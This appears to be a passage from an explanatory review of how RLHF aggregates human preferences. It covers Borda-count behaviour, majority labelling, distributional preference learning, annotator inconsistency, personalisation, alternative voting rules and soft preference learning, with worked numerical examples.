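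More encouragingly, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, presented at ICML in 2026, shows that RLHF can make a chatbot nearly as useful on average as the best possible model if the sampled responses match what the chatbot produced before RLHF. A mismatch causes some unavoidable loss, but the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The two-option proof shows that no such guarantee can hold for every conceivable population, so any such result needs assumptions about people's utilities and choices. The earlier bounds that Halpern and colleagues survey assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that annotators choose more randomly when two responses are close in utility. The worst-case loss grows as annotators' choices become more decisive, because a decisive choice looks the same whether the gap in utility is large or small.

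The developers' penalty for drifting from the original chatbot also affects what users see. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in the idealised case, the higher a response's Borda count, the more training raises its probability relative to the original chatbot. A response that was initially very rare may stay rare even if it has the highest count. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, also from ICML 2026, proves that even with the penalty, Borda count still fails key requirements from voting theory.

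### How developers turn judgements into labels

Developers sometimes collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. Every win rate in the training data is then 0 or 1, so ranking by Borda count means ranking by the number of rivals that a response beats, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the three-option example, option a now has two wins, b has one and c has none, so a comes first. Only the preparation of the data has changed, not the annotators or the training formula. Keeping the majority's verdict wouldn't help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, since they would lose every vote.

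Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that ordinary RLHF may already follow majority preferences. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and one annotator's judgements may form a cycle. They prove that if one response beats every other in the data (the Condorcet winner), the reward model gives it the highest score. If all the majority preferences are consistent with a single ranking, the model reproduces that ranking.

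This follows from the Borda theorem. With one judgement per pair, the win rates are again 0 or 1, and a response that has beaten all its rivals has the most wins. But each "majority" is one person, who may disagree with most of the population.

Suppose that, in the three-option example, developers draw a new annotator at random for each pair. The chance that a wins both its comparisons is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. The chance that b wins both is 0.4 × 0.9, which is also 36 per cent. The data are therefore as likely to make b the Condorcet winner as a, even though most people prefer a to each alternative. Over many prompts with this pattern, a would win an average of 1.2 comparisons per prompt and b would win 1.3. A reward model that generalises across similar prompts would probably learn from those averages, which would bring back the Borda order.

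Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", because developers use one annotator per comparison mainly to save money. They recommend majority-voted labels for developers who can afford several annotators per comparison. Their assumption also doesn't guarantee every basic property. If the only three judgements for a prompt form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), the model gives all three responses the same score, even though everyone who compared A and B preferred A.

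### When the model cannot score each response freely

A real reward model computes every score from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that sharing parameters can make the model violate even unanimity, the requirement that a response everyone prefers to another should score higher. Borda count always meets this requirement.

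They study linear reward models, which multiply each feature of a response by a weight and add the results. Their construction has three main responses with two features each: a is (2, 1), b is (1, 1) and c is (0, 0). Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank them a, b, c and 40 per cent rank them c, b, a. The best-fitting scores place b halfway between a and c. The first feature alone can produce these scores, so it gets a weight of about 0.27 and the second gets a weight of zero.

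We now add a near-copy of each response. The copy of c has very slightly less of the first feature and, by an even smaller amount, more of the second. Everyone prefers the copy to c, because the majority like both features but care far more about the second, while the minority dislike the first and are indifferent to the second. But the fitted model still gives the second feature almost no weight, so the loss of the first lowers the copy's score below c's. The large disagreement about a, b and c determines the weights, and the small difference on which everyone agrees has too little influence to change them.

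Ge and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur with a broad family of training losses. Labeling comparisons by majority vote restores agreement with a majority ranking, when one exists that the model can express, but it does not restore unanimity. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, from ICLR 2026, applies the problem to chatbots that developers train with a list of principles. If principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity are treated as voters, a response that is better on every principle can still get the lower score.

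These proofs show that failures can happen, but not how often. The linear model also holds the features fixed, whereas developers often train them along with the weights. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that richer features bring their own difficulty. A model that can't distinguish two responses must score them equally, so it misses any real preference between them. But if it can distinguish every response, it may face cycles that no set of scores can fit. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two-thirds of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model would have to score each response log 2 higher than the one it beats, which is impossible because the three differences must add up to zero. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, covering jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues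 often found the best fit at an intermediate level of detail.

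## Can hidden disagreement be detected, and what can be done about it?

An ordinary reward model may give the same score to a response that everyone finds acceptable and to one that half the annotators love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which trains the model to give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that people's judgements of the response may depend on information the model doesn't have.

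### A range of scores

DPL has two versions. The mean-and-variance version gives each response a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It predicts a comparison from the chance that a score drawn from one response's curve is higher than a score drawn from the other's. When an annotator prefers a to b, the training loss is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

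where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose a's mean is 1 higher than b's. If both standard deviations are 0.1, the model is practically certain that an annotator will prefer a. If both are 2, it predicts only a 64 per cent chance. An ordinary reward model could predict 64 per cent only by moving the two scores closer together, which would also change its predictions about other responses.

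The categorical version uses ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 and gives each response a probability for every score. Unlike a bell curve, it can represent two opposed camps by putting half the probability at each end.

If annotators really are split over a response, its range should stay wide however many of them the developers ask. These ranges do not measure uncertainty from scarce data, which shrinks as developers collect more comparisons.

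Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. Options from 0.8 upwards had a utility of either twice their number or zero, depending on a coin flip hidden from the model. Average utility therefore always equalled the option's number, but the Borda count fell from 0.9 just below the threshold to 0.45 just above it. The ordinary model's scores also fell at the threshold, while DPL gave the options above it wide ranges of scores.

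For a whole dataset, they summarise the ranges in one number:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathrm{E}(\sigma^2)}$$

r² is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. If the responses' mean scores have a variance of 3 and the scores for a single response have an average variance of 1, r² is 0.75, and the method attributes the remaining quarter to hidden context.

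### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness

The main experiment, from 2023, used reward models built on Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, and the Anthropic dataset mentioned earlier. Pooling that dataset's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness hides which objective is behind each one. The mean-and-variance version gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions r² was lowest on the combined data, so both detected the conflict without any label marking it. An r² is informative only when compared with another from the same version, because 0.53 was the result for combined data in one version and for harmlessness data alone in the other.

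The researchers then counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful response in 187 pairs of one safe and one harmful response. They also tried a cautious way of using DPL, which ranks each response by the score that only 1 per cent of draws from its distribution fall below. For a bell curve, this is about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. A harmful response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 would get about −1.5, while a safe one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would get about −0.2 and rank higher.

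| Reward model | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, combined data | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, combined data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

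The last column shows how often each model agreed with annotators about which of two responses was more helpful. With cautious scoring, the categorical version of DPL nearly halved the standard model's errors, from 47 pairs to 25, but lost two points of accuracy. Without cautious scoring, both versions of DPL preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. The improvement therefore came from cautious scoring, which requires a model that predicts a range of scores.

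The researchers had also made the hidden context stronger than it was in the original data. The requests in the two halves were so different that a model could tell from a request which objective applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When it judged by the same objective as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63 per cent of the time, which is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. The researchers also tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on any of them. Training a chatbot this way involves searching for responses that score well, so it might find harmful ones to which the reward model wrongly gives a high, narrow range of scores.

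In a talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell called detecting hidden context "kind of the main utility" of the method. He advised developers who find wide ranges to look more carefully at their data and try to record more of the context.

### Which response is the divisive one?

DPL draws the two scores in a comparison independently, even though the same annotator judges both responses. It can therefore attribute disagreement to the wrong response. Suppose a and b both take the same side on a political question, b is slightly better written, and c stays neutral. Half the annotators value a at 10 and b at 11. The other half value a at −11 and b at −10. Everyone values c at 0. Then b beats a every time, and c splits the vote evenly with each.

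In the data, a never beats b, as it sometimes would if their ranges overlapped, so b's range must lie wholly above a's. Since c splits evenly with both, half of its range must lie below a's and half above b's. The best-fitting model therefore treats c as divisive and the two partisan responses, a and b, as uncontroversial. Cautious scoring then puts c last, and a chatbot trained on those scores would take sides.

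The votes would have been the same if a and b had been uncontroversial and half the annotators had loved c while the rest hated it, so votes on these three responses can't show which are divisive. Votes on other responses may help. If most of those responses are uncontroversial and have a clear order, the model fits them best with narrow ranges and assigns the wide ranges to a and b. The artificial test made this easier because four-fifths of its options were uncontroversial. A wide range is therefore better evidence that hidden context exists than that it affects a particular response.

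### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Wide ranges can also come from people who answer the same question differently at different times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such people in two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases where a person had rated an identical exchange twice and the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person probably had no real preference. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot. For example, one annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54.

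In the other dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same annotator's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, which may be partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests.

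These are ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier. They also have not shown that removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. Still, their results make DPL harder to use, because the same wide range could mean either that annotators need clearer instructions or that someone must decide whose values should count. Asking some annotators the same question again later would help to tell these cases apart, but it would miss cases where one annotator consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another consistently takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

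### Learning more about each annotator

Asking each person the same question twice also helps show whether an even split comes from indifferent people or from two committed camps. Indifferent people will repeat their first answer about half the time, while committed people will nearly always repeat it.

Shirali and colleagues use this idea to correct direct preference optimisation. The ordinary method goes wrong partly because it ignores how much the gap in utility between two responses varies from person to person. They prove that practical learning methods cannot estimate this variance from anonymous data, but can if each comparison is linked to one other comparison by the same person. The two comparisons can involve different responses, since a model trained on many such pairs can predict how often someone would repeat an answer. In a small simulation with three types of user, the ordinary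 method favoured a compromise, while the corrected one favoured the options with the highest average utility.

The correction is only approximate. An exact method is possible if someone of every type judges every pair, but it uses only unanimous verdicts. Suppose there are two types, and one scores option a 3 points above option b while the other scores it 1 point below. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of both choosing a rather than both choosing b are e³ × e⁻¹ = e², so the unanimous verdicts are enough to recover the sum of the two score differences, 3 − 1 = 2. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any exact method of this direct kind has to discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids that waste, but it requires training more models.

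In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) ask how many times each person must repeat a comparison on the same task before developers can rank AI models by average utility. The answer depends on Δ, the smallest gap in average utility between two models. The obvious method is to estimate each person's utilities and average them, but the number of repeats then grows with 1/Δ². With better methods it grows only with log(1/Δ), and no method can improve on that. Shrinking the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 then roughly doubles the number of repeats instead of multiplying it by a hundred. One of their methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average.

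Collecting even a few repeated answers from each person would be a change from current practice. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user across all subjects. Their proofs also assume that a person's repeated answers are independent, but people remember what they said before. Repeated answers also can't show how strongly someone feels if she always picks the option she likes better, however slightly.

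Developers can also tailor scores to each user instead of using one score for everybody. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden variable for each user from that user's comparisons, then let the reward model's scores depend on it. This predicted preferences more accurately in datasets with diverse users. A chatbot built this way could tell a low-income student about the Pell Grant without telling everyone else. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may also narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. Personalisation does not help when one decision affects many people, such as how to divide a shared budget.

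### Working without identities

Companies often cannot tell who made which comparison because they have anonymised the data. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) work around the missing identities by assuming that anyone's preferences are roughly a weighted sum of a few shared directions. Their method, P3L, turns each recorded behaviour into a list of numbers and subtracts the losing behaviour's numbers from the winner's in every comparison. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user answers a few questions, and the method gives more weight to the directions that best predict her answers.

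They tested it on simulated driving, reaching, walking and kitchen tasks. It predicted new users' preferences more accurately than Poddar and colleagues' method, needed far fewer resources to train and led to competitive task performance. It also accepts any number of answers from a new user, while the older method needs a fixed number and sometimes learns to ignore the user variable.

The anonymous votes may contribute less than this suggests. Reversing a vote only flips the sign of a difference, and signs affect principal component analysis only by changing the average. The directions it finds therefore depend mostly on how the behaviours vary, and much of the personalisation must come from the new user's own answers. That may be enough to serve her, but it does not show what the original annotators wanted or how much they cared. Kalra and colleagues also have not tried the method on chatbots.

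### Another voting rule

Developers who keep anonymous comparisons can still replace Borda count. In an appendix, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the share of people who prefer one response to another, then applying whichever voting rule the developers choose. The Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head wins, and maximin, which scores a response by its worst head-to-head result, need only these shares. Both would choose option a in the earlier three-option example.

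Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count is the only rule awarding points by rank that can be computed from the share of annotators who prefer each response in a pair. Other such rules need whole rankings. Suppose two annotators rank three responses b, a, c and c, a, b. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if they had ranked them a, b, c and c, b, a. But a has no first-place votes in the first case and one in the second, so a rule that counts first places cannot be computed from the pairwise shares.

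An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, build other voting rules into the training loss. One of their losses imitates the Copeland rule, and another imitates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgements. In artificial elections with five, seven or nine options, these losses came closer to their target rules than the ordinary loss did. However, the Copeland loss may actually imitate Kemeny, because when it is sharp enough to ignore margins, it adds a fixed penalty for every judgement that the scores contradict. Copeland and Kemeny pick the same winner whenever one option beats all the others, but they can differ when majorities form a cycle. The tests did not include training a chatbot.

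Nash learning from human feedback trains the chatbot, without using scores, towards a mixture of responses that wins at least half the time against any other mixture. If one response beats every other, the chatbot always gives that response. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the chatbot gives each a third of the time.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by their distortion, the worst-case measure that the 2020 work also used. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and η is a number for how sharply people's choices follow them. When η is large, Nash learning has a distortion of at most about η/2, and no method that gets one anonymous comparison from each person can guarantee lower distortion. RLHF would choose the Borda winner if there were no penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. Halpern and colleagues give the Borda winner's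 worst-case distortion as at least about η and at most a multiple of η².

An example shows where η/2 comes from. Suppose η is 20 and, out of 100 people, one values a at 1 and b at 0, while the other 99 value a at 0 and b at 0.001. The one person almost certainly votes for a. The others are so close to indifferent that each votes for b only about 50.5 per cent of the time, so the overall vote is almost exactly tied. Yet a is worth 1 in total and b about 0.1, a ratio of about 10, which is η/2.

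With the drift penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best chatbot that drifts no further. Under the same penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η, or without limit, depending on which pairs annotators compare. These are worst-case results, so they do not show which method would serve a typical population better.

### Another training step

Even an accurate reward model can lead to a chatbot that almost never expresses a minority view. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace this to the last stage of RLHF, where developers set the strength of the drift penalty with a number β. If a share p of people prefer one of two responses, the trained chatbot gives it with a probability proportional to

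$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\; p^{1/\beta}$$

where π_ref is its probability under the original chatbot. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer the first response and the original chatbot gave both equally often. With β at 0.1, the ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 4¹⁰ to 1, about a million to one, so the chatbot gives the majority's choice 99.9999 per cent of the time.

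A larger β would soften this but would also tie the chatbot more closely to its original behaviour, because the penalty does two jobs at once. It rewards variety, and it rewards responses that the original chatbot was likely to give. Slocum and colleagues separate the two in a method they call Soft Preference Learning. A new number α controls variety, and the probability becomes proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\; p^{1/\alpha}$$

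In the same example, an α of 0.5 gives the majority's response 94 per cent of the time, and an α of 1 gives it 80 per cent of the time, which matches the majority's share of the population.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, with this method and, for comparison, with direct preference optimisation. When asked for short stories about a doctor, the model trained with direct preference optimisation kept reusing the same name and family relationship. The new version varied them more, and its text deteriorated less than when the researchers added variety in the usual way, by choosing each word more randomly. It also did better on hard mathematics problems when it had many attempts. Quality began to fall at full proportionality, and the best results came from settings between that and the usual one.

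Proportionality may not be what users need, either. If a fifth of annotators want to read about the Pell Grant, a proportional chatbot would mention it in about a fifth of its answers, whoever was asking, and most low-income students would still miss it. Slocum and colleagues also report that raters disagreed on 37 per cent of the comparisons in their training data, and that much of this was probably random error. Amplifying the majority helps by removing these errors, but it also removes a minority's views when the disagreement reflects different values. Developers cannot tell from anonymous comparisons how much of each they are removing.
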